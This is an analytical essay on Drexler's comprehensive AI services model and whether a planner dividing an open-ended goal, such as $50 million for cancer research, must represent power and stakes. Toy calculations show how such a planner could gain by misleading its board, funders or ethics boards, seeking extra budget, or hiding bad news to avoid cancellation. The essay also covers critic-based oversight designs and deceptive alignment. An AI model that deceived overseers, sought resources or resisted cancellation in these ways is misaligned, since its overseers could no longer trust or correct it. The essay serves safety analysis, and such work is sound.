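# Whether the planner in a system of AI services must model power and stakes

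## The services design and the question about its planner

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of what very capable artificial intelligence could look like. Eric Drexler set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He describes a large collection of AI systems in which each does a particular job for somebody and general ability belongs to the collection as a whole. Earlier writing on the subject had mostly imagined a single artificial agent, better than people at every task, acting on the world to achieve its own goals. Drexler thinks the collection could give people practically everything they wanted from the single agent, at much lower risk.

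A system of AI services still needs a planner, a component that turns large, vague goals into subtasks and assigns them, along with money and computers, to other components. Drexler treats planning as one more service. His critics reply that any component that divides up a large goal has to model resources, obstacles and other people, and that one with such a model is still a strategically aware agent, even if it is called a planner.

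### What a service is

For Drexler, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. The limits are what matter for safety. An AI system counts as a service if it delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler's favourite example is translation. The system receives a text, returns it in another language, and the episode ends. In his 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the translator is a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. Such a system could hold an enormous amount of knowledge, and Drexler would like it to, because a good model of chemistry helps it translate a chemistry textbook and a good model of human motives helps it translate a novel. This knowledge gives the translator no use for a second data centre or for staying switched on after the translation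 is done. Drexler reasons that developers who optimise hard for quality and efficiency penalise computation spent on anything except the translation. Whether real training does this so cleanly is an empirical question, but the example shows how one system could combine broad knowledge of the world with a narrow job.

### How narrow systems could add up to general ability

A translator cannot fold proteins or drive a car, but Drexler argues that a collection of such specialized services can be general. He takes general intelligence to be an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. In a person, the same brain learns and performs, but in software these can be separate because one system can build another. A collection that includes the service of building new services can therefore meet a demand that no existing member can meet. In the talk, Drexler says that the comprehensiveness in CAIS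 (the C) provides the generality in AGI, or artificial general intelligence (the G). Some services work out what the client wants, others design and train a new specialist, and others test it before it is put to work. No single system has to be good at everything.

Drexler also draws on how large organisations work. A drug company does things that no employee could do alone, and it would gain very little by combining expertise in organic chemistry and financial management in one person. Something similar can happen inside a single AI system. He cites the translation model of Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to several small networks out of a pool of thousands. The small networks developed their specialities during training, without anyone assigning them.

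Drexler argues that one general agent would be no simpler than a set of services, because it would need all the same competences and coordination, hidden inside it where nobody could inspect them. This seems right, and it implies that the services need that coordination too. Drexler accepts this, and says that a full set of services would include one that coordinates the others.

One part of the 2019 account is out of date. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay from more than four years later, the account neglected foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers now adapt to many tasks, and left the impression that each task would get its own model trained from scratch. Drexler's later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, incorporates large language models and keeps the central idea that general intelligence can be a property of a flexible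 system of services. The shift to foundation models matters for the planner because a planner built on one comes with a great deal of knowledge about the world, whether or not the job requires it.

### The agent Drexler wants to do without

The danger in the older picture comes from combining great ability with an open-ended goal, one that has no finishing point and no fixed limit on the means. Maximising a company's profit is the standard example. Even a goal about something small can be open-ended if it calls for the best possible result, because the machine then has no point at which to stop. Drexler recalls a conversation from around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky observed that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

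Seizing resources in order to play chess is an instrumental subgoal, something an agent seeks because it helps with a further goal. Some subgoals help with many different goals. Drexler takes a list of these from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An agent with an open-ended goal has a reason to pursue all of them, even if the goal itself is harmless.

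In a more dangerous example than chess, Drexler imagines somebody giving a system driven by reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and a numerical score) read and write access to the whole internet and setting it to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet on a share price falling, then raise the value of the bet by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

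Bounded tasks are supposed to remove the motive to seek power. A system that has one sentence to translate gains nothing from a power grid, and effort spent on acquiring one would make it a worse translator. Drexler thinks that essentially all practical tasks are bounded or can be made so. He does not say that a world of services would be safe. People could use services to do harm or to build the kind of agent he worries about, and he admits that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous agents. He also doesn't object to agents as such. He calls a self-driving car an agent, but it plans and acts in order to finish a trip, which is a bounded task.

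### A system that advances cancer research

Cancer research is a good test case because people on both sides have used it. *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, opens with a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody does biomedical research as one task, and he divides it into roles. Some people develop techniques, run experiments or model biological systems, others treat patients, and regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups oversee the work. The planner belongs to another group of roles, which he calls research direction and which includes project management and resource allocation.

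Suppose a foundation offers $50 million and tells a system of services to advance cancer research. One service simulates tumours, another proposes molecules, another operates a robotic laboratory and another designs clinical trials. The goal is open-ended. It has no end date, and nothing in it makes $50 million enough. By contrast, a service told to "test these 300 compounds on this cell line by Friday for at most $40,000" can finish the task and stop.

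Someone or something has to turn the foundation's sentence into several hundred instructions like the one about the compounds, deciding which experiments, models and trials to run, in what order, and with what share of the money. A committee could do this, and Drexler expects people to keep the big strategic choices, with AI systems offering them options. But the hard case for his design is when software divides up the work, so suppose a software planner does it. One week the planner has $5 million to spend. It can buy computing time, which would speed up every later simulation, or start a trial with 200 patients, which would produce evidence about humans sooner and might injure some of them.

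### Power, stakes and strategic awareness

Most of the terms for the differences between those two options come from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean whatever helps many different agents reach many different objectives in a given environment. Examples include money, computing power, influence over people, and access to buildings, accounts or patient records. The computing time in the example is power in this sense because it would be just as useful to a bank.

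Stakes, as distinct from power, are who gains or loses what from an outcome, and how reversibly. A patient's death in a trial has very high stakes but may leave the distribution of power unchanged. A large purchase of computing time shifts power, but the immediate stakes are small if the foundation can resell what it doesn't use. Drexler writes that project management and resource allocation call for weighing proposals by their costs and benefits to people as well as their technical merits. This more or less commits him to having stakes represented in that part of the system, though a person could do this instead of the planner.

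Carlsmith uses two further terms for the kind of system he worries about. One is agentic planning, which means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The system need not maximise anything, have long-term goals or be a single piece of software. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it does nothing close to planning. Neither does a language model that writes out a business plan because the prompt asked for one, unless it selects its output to promote some objective. So a planner, in the sense of a component that divides up goals and assigns the pieces, may or may not be doing agentic planning, depending on how it picks the plan and what happens to the plan next.

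An agentic planner is strategically aware if the model it uses to generate plans represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the planner could use that model to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. He adds that strategic awareness comes in degrees.

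AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, fails this test. Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner because it searches through possible moves and replies for lines that lead to a win. But its model covers only where the stones are, where they could go next and who is likely to win from there. More computing power would let AlphaGo search further and play better, and people can switch it off, but no arrangement of stones represents either fact, so AlphaGo can't discover them by searching. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too, though he says he hasn't looked into it closely.

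AlphaGo therefore shows that a system can plan at a superhuman level with no strategic awareness. But AlphaGo only had to plan moves on a board. The cancer planner has $5 million, several suppliers and a foundation that can cancel the programme. The question about computing power is close to its daily work, since it has to decide whether to buy more. The question about being turned off looks more remote, at least at first.

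### Three questions about the planner

It is easy to slide from "the planner must understand power" to "the planner will seek power for itself". There are two steps in between, and each can fail. Three questions keep them apart:

- Must the planner represent power?
- Does it use that representation when it chooses plans?
- Does it thereby have aims of its own?

To say that the planner must model power and stakes is a strong claim. Carlsmith expects strategic awareness to be useful, but his impression is that claims of the form "humans need this ability for this task, so AI will too" have a poor track record. For example, the self-driving cars he had in mind managed without much broad understanding of what is going on, though one might have expected driving to require it.

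Suppose the answer is yes anyway, and the cancer planner runs on a large language model that can discuss shutdown and computing power well. It may still make no use of this knowledge. For example, the schedule might come from a simple routine that scores each proposed experiment by expected information per dollar and funds the list from the top until the money runs out. What the model represents about shutdown never enters the score. An engineer could check this by altering that part of the model and running the routine again. If the schedule stays the same, the planner represents power without using that representation. Carlsmith's term "strategic awareness" requires both, which is sensible for his purposes, but a system can do the first without the second.

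If the routine instead compares whole two-year programmes by how much progress each would bring, it puts the $5 million into computing time first, because every later simulation then finishes sooner. The planner's representation of power now affects which programme it chooses, and the plan acquires power because power is useful. This doesn't show that the planner has aims of its own, meaning that it pursues outcomes nobody assigned to it, or keeps pursuing an assigned outcome after the client has withdrawn it. The foundation chose the goal and set the budget. If it closes the programme, the planner produces no more plans and the remaining computing time goes to somebody else. Carlsmith allows for a system that plans agentically when it has a task and has no other ongoing objectives when it doesn't. Similarly, a consultant who plans a takeover for a client has to understand power in detail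 and use it, but may not want the company.

A planner with aims of its own would behave differently. It might reserve computing time that no experiment needs, arrange the contracts so that the foundation's staff cannot cancel them, or keep issuing instructions after the programme has closed. Ruling out such aims would be valuable, but it would not answer Soares's example, because a planner with no aims beyond the request its client typed can still produce a plan that involves kidnapping test subjects.

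## How planning is meant to work as a bounded service

Drexler thinks that software can do the planning too, even far better than any human. He admits that such a planner would look dangerous. To be useful, it would need a strong model of the outside world and skill at planning and communicating with people. Writers on AI risk had already warned that a machine with these abilities could recruit people as unwitting tools. Drexler still expects great demand for such a planner. So his case for its safety depends on what job it has and who decides what happens to its plans, rather than on it being weak or ignorant.

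### Planning as engineering design

Drexler develops the idea through engineering design, which he treats as a typical planning task. An engineer fits limited means to limited ends. There is only so much steel, time and money, and a bridge has to carry a certain load over a certain river. Drexler's design for the software has several layers. The foundation with $50 million for cancer research can serve as the client here, though planning its spending is harder than designing a bridge.

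The top layer is a conversation. The foundation writes that it wants to advance cancer research, and the software asks for details, perhaps whether a few extra months for many patients would matter more than a cure for one rare tumour. Drexler imagines clients using sketches, gestures and references to earlier designs as well as words. The conversation produces an informal description of a programme.

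A second layer turns the description into a formal specification, a list of objectives and constraints precise enough for software to check. For the foundation, the list might include a $50 million spending limit, a five-year deadline and a rule that no trial starts before an ethics board approves it. The client and the software revise the list together, because people often discover what they want by reading a specification they dislike.

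Below that, software runs a loop of generating and testing. It writes a candidate programme, simulates how it would go, scores the result against the specification and repeats with another. The scores also reflect constraints too general or too obvious for anyone to have typed. A shared library keeps useful parts of old designs for later searches to build on. Designs that score well must still pass a screening, with help from AI systems, and a comparison with rival designs before anyone builds one. Developers then use experience with the finished product to upgrade the design software in a separate process. Drexler expects the work to be divided more finely in practice, because designing a chip has little in common with designing an aircraft or a route for synthesising a molecule.

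The planner's job in this arrangement can be bounded even when the client's goal isn't. If the foundation asks for ten candidate programmes by Friday, using at most 5,000 hours of computing, the planner's task ends on Friday even though cancer research continues. The plans refer to the foundation's $50 million, but the planner doesn't spend any of it.

In the second layer, the open-ended goal "advance cancer research" becomes a bounded task with a budget, a deadline and a definition of progress that somebody has to supply. Drexler regards working out what clients want as part of the design work, so he sees human oversight as a source of value rather than a delay. This is easier to believe about a bridge than about a research programme, where unstated constraints matter more because the work can go wrong in many more ways that the client never thought of.

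Drexler applies to these components the argument he made for the translator, that developers who select for efficiency weed out side activities. He adds that no component in the design has the task of optimising its own structure or "a utility function over states of the world", meaning a numerical ranking of all the ways the world could turn out. (He makes a similar claim about the system of services as a whole, which needs its own argument.)

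The scoring step more or less ranks states of the world, as a critic could object, because it ranks simulated futures, some with more surviving patients than others. But ranking plans by their effects is different from bringing about the best effects, just as a chess commentator can rank moves without playing them. The planner stays limited to ranking only if its developers score it so that it gains nothing when somebody acts on its advice.

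### Advice that gains nothing from being accepted

Bostrom calls an AI system that only answers questions an oracle. Some people had hoped that oracles would be safer than agents. Drexler points out that the distinction blurs, because an oracle affects the world through the clients who act on its answers. If developers optimise its advice to produce good results in the world, its task includes getting clients to accept that advice.

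He proposes to score the advice by the results it would have *if* the client accepted it. Drexler puts this in words only, but it is short in symbols. Let V be the value of a plan if the client carries it out, let P be the probability that the client accepts it, and suppose that a rejected plan is worth nothing. Then

- scored by results, a plan is worth P × V;
- scored conditionally on acceptance, it is worth V.

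Suppose the foundation's planner has two plans to offer, with invented values:

| Plan | Value if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Score by results | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 90% | 7.2 | 8 |

The first rule picks B and the second picks A. The first rule reflects the fact that a plan the board will approve is worth more than a better plan it will probably reject, but it also gives the planner a reason to mislead the board. Suppose that playing down the risks to patients would raise A's chance of acceptance to 80%. Under the first rule, A's score would rise from 5 to 8 and beat B's, although the plan is no better. Under the second rule, A's score stays at 10 whatever the planner tells the board about the risks, so the planner gains nothing by misleading them.

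Drexler expects an oracle working under the first rule to, at a minimum, distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks to steer fallible clients towards the plan it rates best. The standard problems of goal-seeking agents then return. The second rule removes this particular incentive to steer clients, because the expected value of an outcome, given an action, doesn't depend on how probable the action is.

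That last step needs a condition that he doesn't discuss. Suppose the foundation accepts bold plans only in years when it has enough money in reserve to rescue them. The accepted bold plans will then look good partly because the foundation accepted them in good years. A planner scored this way could do well by writing advice that appeals only to clients who were going to succeed anyway. A cleaner score is the result expected if the client carried out the plan whether or not it would have chosen to, and estimating that takes a simulation or an experiment. This looks fixable, but developers could easily get it wrong. They could also return to the first rule without noticing if they average results over every plan the system offers and count each rejected plan as zero.

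Drexler is more worried about competition. Even if every developer scores advice conditionally, customers may choose the planner whose plans they most enjoy reading. Suppose three firms sell planners to foundations, and an accident of training makes one firm's proposals a little more flattering. That planner sells more copies, and the next year the other firms imitate it. The market has then selected for planners whose plans get accepted, even though no developer made acceptance an objective. Drexler compares this to news, where the stories that attract the most attention are often false. Without effective counter-pressure, he expects competition will often favour systems that strongly manipulate people, and he says it already does.

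### What goes on the menu

Honest advice can still be terrible advice. Drexler says so in a note to his own proposal: keeping dangerous options off the menu depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment, and scoring advice conditionally doesn't help with it. In the example, plan A might have earned its 10 because the estimate counts tumours cured and leaves out how the programme finds its patients. A planner with no interest in persuading anybody would still put A first. (Whether a bounded planner would also produce plans that seek power is a further question.)

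His next safeguard is to leave the choice to people. The planner presents several options, with the expected costs, benefits and risks of each, because people's preferences often don't reduce to one consistent number. Drexler suggests using Pareto criteria to select these options, which means excluding any option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

For example, the foundation's planner might find three programmes. The first would have a treatment ready in four years and put 200 patients at risk, the second would take two years and put 1,000 at risk, and the third would take four years and put 600 at risk. The third drops out because the first is just as fast and puts fewer patients at risk. The foundation itself then chooses between the other two by weighing speed against safety.

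Pareto criteria rarely exclude extreme options, though. A programme that takes one year because it experiments on people without their consent is faster than all the others, so nothing beats it in every respect. It stays in the set even if the assessment lists all its harms, so something else has to remove it.

Drexler suggests that a planner could consult a predictive model of human approval. He credits the idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Most writing is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it, so a system could learn what people find acceptable from news, history, fiction and law. The planner could use the model to drop options with predictable and excessive side effects, and to raise matters the client forgot to mention. But predicting whether people would approve of an outcome is a different problem from predicting the outcome, so the model could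 reject a plan that openly includes kidnapping and still accept one whose harms nobody foresaw.

Drexler concedes that criteria for approval may be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, where the classic problems of giving a machine the right values return. This concession is important because a planner with an open-ended goal and a large budget has that kind of task.

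He would rather not hand over such a task whole, so he divides biomedical research into roles. This lets people keep control where law and institutions already require it, which he lists as investment decisions, experiments on living subjects and clinical use. AI systems could help the overseers by describing what each proposal would do to people and by directing scarce human attention to the worrying parts. Other AI systems would act as critics, examining the scope and effects of proposed plans.

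This is a good answer to the kidnapping example. An ethics board would notice a trial whose patients never agreed to take part. But the board reviews one trial at a time, so it is much less likely to notice a problem with the programme as a whole. Whoever directs the research has to notice such problems, using whatever the planner provides.

### Whether people would go on choosing

Drexler's proposal depends on people keeping strategic decisions even when software could make better ones, and he gives reasons to expect that they will. In missile guidance or high-frequency trading, whoever waits for a human to decide loses, so competition pushes people to let machines decide. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and vaguer criteria, and they usually allow more time. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from, so Drexler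 sees little competitive advantage in letting the system decide.

A person can take time to approve a strategy that software or soldiers later carry out fast. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice. If there is no time for slow approval, Drexler thinks a person could still look down the list of plans, which should all be good, and make "a quick, gut choice". He also expects senior people to want to keep their authority, unless someone more powerful takes it from them.

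The argument about authority seems right for heads of government and most chief executives. The argument that a gut choice keeps the person in control is weaker. Someone who picks from five options in a minute controls which one happens but has almost no control over what they contain. If the same planner wrote all five and estimated all their risks, it made most of the decision before the person saw them. Some people may also prefer not to choose at all. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his recent essays, lists when people would still want agents as one of the subjects he says little about.

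### A planner that understands power

In the chapter on world knowledge, Drexler argues that developers can bound a system's task without bounding its knowledge, and that some tasks need knowledge of indefinite scope. He says developers could also restrict what a component knows, and that this might help with safety, but the services model doesn't rely on it. Showing that a planner has to understand money, rivals and governments therefore doesn't refute the model. Where developers do train separate modules for separate subjects, he expects the borders between them to be soft and drawn for efficiency rather than to limit what any part can do.

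He also expects superhuman advice on strategy, and gives nuclear war as an example. A planner could not give useful advice on nuclear war without representing who can destroy whom and what each side would do to prevent it. *Book Review*, a discussion of the 2019 report on the blog Slate Star Codex, interprets the report as allowing for strategy services that run presidential campaigns, steer Fortune 500 companies and advise governments.

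Drexler could answer yes to the first question about the planner, whether it represents power. He could probably also answer yes to the second, whether it uses that representation, because strategic advice that ignored shifts in power would be bad advice. He disagrees with his critics on the third, whether the planner has aims of its own. He claims that it has no task of optimising the world, and proving that it needs strategic awareness doesn't refute this claim.

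He still needs to explain why a planner with all this knowledge would keep to its task. He again uses the translator as his model. He thinks many other tasks could follow the same pattern, including some as large as engineering a city's transport, but he calls it an open question how many would. His opposite extreme is autonomous corporations that maximise profit without constraint, where the same breadth of understanding could create enormous risks. A planner working on an open-ended goal falls somewhere between the two. It delivers a document and stops, like the translator, but the document is about how to get things done in the world.

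### From services to open agencies

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (February 2023) redescribes the planner with large language models in mind. He uses "open agency" to mean an organisation of AI systems and people in which different members propose plans, criticise them, carry them out and monitor the results. He contrasts it with a single opaque agent that does all of this internally.

The planner in this version is a set of generative models. The client gives them a goal as a prompt, perhaps with a budget and a rough outline of the kind of plan it wants, and they return many different plans. Most are discarded, and independent systems compare and evaluate the rest. AI agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while other agents monitor the results and the plan is revised. Drexler thinks this arrangement suits jobs that need many skills over a long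 time, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but he accepts a single agent for driving a car.

Treating the goal as a prompt is meant to make the planner easier to correct. Safety researchers worry that an agent might defend its goal against people who try to change it, but a generative model that has just written twenty plans for one goal will write twenty for another if given a different prompt. The planner also has to output its plans as descriptions that other components can act on, which people can inspect. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations.

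Drexler also warns against a "natural misconception". The open agency describes roles and relationships, so he allows that large models of any capability could fill any or all of the roles. In *Book Review*, by contrast, nobody could ask the campaign-running service to design a rocket. Although each role would be narrow, the model that plans the foundation's research programme could also write its press releases and audit its accounts, and it could understand in detail how to take over a company.

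One commenter on the essay saw "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget", which could pull the whole system off course even if each part behaved well. Another replied that the pressure works against this, because every deception leaves a record and people stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them. The same reader guessed that using many models to check one another would take 10 to 20 times the hardware. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Open Agency Model* replied that a single agent would also write out its plans, and that people also need ways to look inside the models. This last objection is strong, because a written plan shows what the planner proposes but not why it proposes that or what it left out.

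In the 2023 essay, Drexler suggests that language models could be fitted to their roles by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. A person who rates a plan from reading it measures how attractive the plan is, which is closer to its chance of acceptance than to its value if carried out. The 2023 planner therefore needs the 2019 report's conditional rule at least as much as the 2019 planner did, but the essay doesn't mention it.

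Over the following years, Drexler continued to argue in his online essay series, *AI Prospects*, that safety can come from the way a system is organised, including in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025). *Orchestrating Intelligence*, published that June, discusses what developers had begun to call agentic systems, in which one model directs several specialised ones. Drexler observes there that being a generalist has itself become a specialised role. The planner now exists as a product, usually called an orchestrator.

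The fullest recent statement is *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on 27 of these essays. It is undated, but a footnote mentions Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so it dates from late November 2025 or later. Drexler bases his approach there on how people run large projects, such as a flight to the Moon. Several AI systems compete to write better plans and sharper criticisms of each other's plans. People choose among the plans, with advice from other AI systems that point out problems and explain trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with a defined budget and authority, and the results feed back into both the plans and the goals.

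The 2019 report relied on developers training each component to do only its job, but it also included a second safeguard. Drexler argued there that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems that nobody trusts individually, if several systems compete to propose answers and a varied set of critics looks for misleading ones. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he makes this idea central to his case for safety, arguing that trust comes from the structure and that no single component is critical. He still lists deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, among the real risks, and calls it an engineering and governance problem. Relying on the structure makes the design less fragile, since one planner with its own aims need not ruin it, but it also makes the critics' independence essential. If the same large model fills every role, as the 2023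 essay permits, the critics may well share the planner's blind spots.

As in 2019, Drexler still has people choose among the plans, and he still separates what a system understands from what it pursues. He now draws this distinction more sharply. He argues that self-preservation shaped animals from the beginning, whereas goal-directed behaviour in AI systems is a learned pattern that context activates. A model can therefore, in his view, "reason brilliantly about self-preservation without being organized around it". He grants that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would favour gathering resources and protecting itself, but he thinks developers can avoid those conditions through their choice of design and tasks.

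One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, called the recent overview "vague big metaphors that fail to explain anything mechanistically". The complaint is partly fair when applied to the planner. The 2019 report at least gives a rule for scoring advice and a sequence of steps from a client's wish to a finished design, whereas *Framework for a Hypercapable World* relies mostly on the resemblance to human institutions. The guide defends the essays as an attempt to map what people could build, neither a forecast nor quite a recommendation. Read that way, they establish that a planner of this kind is worth trying to build, but not how much it would have to represent to divide up the foundation's $50 million, or that its plans would be safe to carry out.

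## What a planner must represent to divide up an open-ended goal

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler about the services model. He accepts that developers can train many services to be bounded and short-sighted, but doubts that this works for the planner, which he calls an overseer. Even if every service excels at its own job, something has to combine them for tasks they weren't trained to do together, and Ngo expects this to require a broad understanding of the world.

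Ngo also thinks the overseer would probably need very long episodes. An episode is the period over which training scores a system's behaviour. A translator's episode ends with the translation, so nothing that happens later can raise its score. If an overseer has to carry out a two-year research programme and correct it along the way, its episode lasts two years, and a bigger budget in the first month can raise its score. He worries that a goal-oriented overseer could then use the services for its own goals. If some combination of services can do almost anything, as the services model claims, then an overseer that combines them can too.

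Ngo guesses that Drexler would reply that the overseer itself consists of bounded services, which might separately estimate costs, draft schedules and check progress. Ngo thinks the real disagreement would then be about how well this divided overseer competes with an undivided one. He expects the divided one to do badly, because many complex tasks don't split easily. His example is writing his own essay, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote. He can't see how one service would hold that impression and pass it to another that writes essays.

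He objects to modules only when people are required to specify, or at least understand, what each one does, because systems that learn their own internal divisions have already done better than systems with hand-designed ones. He adds that if people don't have to know what each module does, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

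This objection is reasonable, but "a broad understanding of the world" could mean either knowing what a clinical trial costs or knowing how to win over a board of directors.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the cancer planner has $5 million for the week, divided into ten units of $500,000, and can spend it on two services. A trial service runs small patient trials and produces 3 useful results per unit, but its permit from an ethics board covers only 6 units. A simulation service produces 2 useful results per unit and has enough processors for 8 units. If the planner gives *a* units to trials and *b* units to simulations, it must maximize 3*a* + 2*b* while keeping *a* ≤ 6, *b* ≤ 8 and *a* + *b* ≤ 10.

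The best plan fills the trials first, using 6 units, and puts the other 4 into simulations. That gives 18 + 8 = 26 results. With an eleventh unit, the planner would put it into simulations too and get 28. Economists call this gain of 2 the shadow price of the budget, meaning how much the best achievable result would improve with one more unit of the limited resource.

| Budget | Trials | Simulations | Results | Gain from one more unit |
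|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 26 | 2 |
| 14 | 6 | 8 | 34 | 0 |

When a planner works out how best to divide its money, the same calculation gives the value of having more, so the planner needs no separate assumption that money is useful. Standard software for such problems reports this value, called a shadow price, with the solution. Services could even use these prices to coordinate without a central planner. A planner that allocates a scarce resource well therefore represents power at least in the limited sense that it represents the value of having more of that resource.

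This is no cause for alarm, since airlines use software that computes similar prices for aircraft and crews. If the ten units were computing time, the cancer planner would pass half of Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness, because it could predict exactly what more computing power would do for it. But it has no way to get more, and it treats its budget as fixed.

In the last row of the table, at 14 units, neither service can use any more money, so increasing the budget adds nothing. A bounded task has such a point, but an open-ended goal like "advance cancer research" doesn't, because there is always another simulator to rent or another clinic to equip. The value of extra money may fall as the budget grows, but it never reaches zero.

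### Asking for more money

Now give the planner one more option. It can spend 1 unit on a request to an outside funder, who grants 3 more units with probability *p*. If the funder refuses, the planner has 9 units left and gets 24 results. If the funder agrees, it has 12 units and gets 30. The expected result is

24(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 24 + 6*p*,

which beats 26 when *p* is greater than 1/3.

To choose well, the planner needs to know whether the probability that the funder approves is above or below 1/3, and it can't learn this from facts about trials or simulations. It needs a model of another actor, though the model can be crude. If the funder approved seven of the last ten similar requests, 0.7 is a decent estimate, and the planner can calculate it without knowing what the funder thinks.

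A better model of the funder helps once the planner can also choose how to ask. Then *p* depends on the wording, and the planner can improve its result by searching for the wording with the highest *p*. The calculation doesn't exclude misleading wordings. Drexler's rule of scoring advice conditionally on acceptance doesn't exclude them either, because it only removes the gain from misleading the client. The funder's answer is an event inside the plan, so a plan that misleads the funder has a higher value if the client accepts it.

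Representing resources turns into planning for power here, because the planner can now change the budget, which used to be a fixed limit. The planner is otherwise the same program with the same objective, and it still has no aims of its own. If the foundation deletes the option of asking, the planner goes back to the plan with 26 results.

The threshold of 1/3 would also be the same for a planner working for a bank instead of on cancer. Asking costs 1 unit and brings in 3*p* units on average. Each unit is worth 2 results, but this factor multiplies both the cost and the average return, so it cancels. This is a small example of power as Carlsmith defines it, because money helps with many different objectives, which gives planners with very different objectives the same reason to seek it.

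The cancelling works only while extra money has a use. Suppose the simulation service had processors for 4 units instead of 8. The planner could still get 26 results from its original 10 units, but a successful request would also yield only 26, because both services would be full. Asking would bring an expected 24 + 2*p* results, which is never more than 26. Drexler is right about bounded tasks in this respect, since a planner that knew all about the funder could still have no reason to ask.

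### Permits, vetoes and rivals

The same arithmetic gives the shadow price of each limit, which is the number of extra results the planner would gain if the limit were raised by one unit. If the ethics board let the trial service use a seventh unit, the planner could move one unit from simulations and gain 3 − 2 = 1 result, so the permit has a shadow price of 1. The limit on processors has a shadow price of 0 because the plan uses only 4 of the 8 available units. As long as the permit is fixed, its shadow price doesn't change the plan. Once the planner can apply for a larger permit, it needs to estimate how the board will respond, and if it can lobby the board, it needs to know what would change the members' minds.

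The other half of Carlsmith's test, the question about being turned off, applies to vetoes. Suppose the foundation will fund the same programme for a second round unless it cancels in between, which has a 20% chance. Over two rounds, the planner can expect 26 + 0.8 × 26 = 46.8 results. If it spends 1 unit of the first round's money on a progress report that cuts the chance of cancellation to 10%, it can expect 24 + 0.9 × 26 = 47.4. The report is worth writing because it adds 0.6 expected results, and it would add the same amount if it lowered the chance of cancellation by hiding bad news.

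Cancelling a programme is different from switching off the planner. Drexler's planner only writes plans. If it stops after delivering one, another planner can write the next, so keeping the first one running adds nothing to the results. An overseer of Ngo's kind stays in charge and makes corrections for two years. If nobody could easily take over from it, switching it off would worsen the results, as cancelling the programme would, and an accurate model of the programme would include that fact.

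Rivals are harder to model than funders or ethics boards. If a bank wants the same processors, the price the planner should offer depends on what the bank will bid, and the bank's bid depends on what it expects the planner to offer. A table of past approvals doesn't help much here, because the bank adjusts to what the planner does.

### What happens to the patients

The example has so far counted only results. Suppose the foundation decides that the risk to patients in each unit of trials cancels out 1.5 of its 3 results. Trials are now worth 1.5 per unit, less than simulations, so the best plan puts 8 units into simulations and 2 into trials. It scores 16 + 3 = 19, while the original plan now scores 17. Counting the stakes has changed the best plan, and the planner needed the figure of 1.5 to find the new one.

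But the foundation could have reached the same plan by ordering "no more than 2 units of trials". A planner with this order finds the right division without representing patients. Somebody has to represent the stakes, but it can be someone other than the planner if they can turn the stakes into limits ahead of time. This works for harms they foresee, but the limit becomes wrong when circumstances change, for example if a safer drug makes the trials less risky.

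Training for results pushes a planner to represent power, but to represent stakes only to the extent that the developers put them in the score. If a planner ignores the funder when *p* is 0.8, it gets 26 results where it could have expected 28.8, and developers who train for results will correct it. If it ignores the patients, it gets just as many results. Developers therefore have to make a deliberate effort to get a planner to represent stakes, while ordinary training teaches it about power, which makes it more dangerous.

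### The good regulator theorem

One example can't show what every planner must represent. Several researchers have looked for a general proof that whatever controls a system well must contain a model of it.

The classic attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They define a regulator as anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, as a cow's nervous system does with its blood temperature. They measure success by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero if the same thing always happens and grows as the outcomes spread out. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy gives one fixed response to each state of the system.

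The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes. The regulator could lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting towards whichever outcome is more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. Where two responses lead to the same outcome, it can drop one. This leaves a function from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

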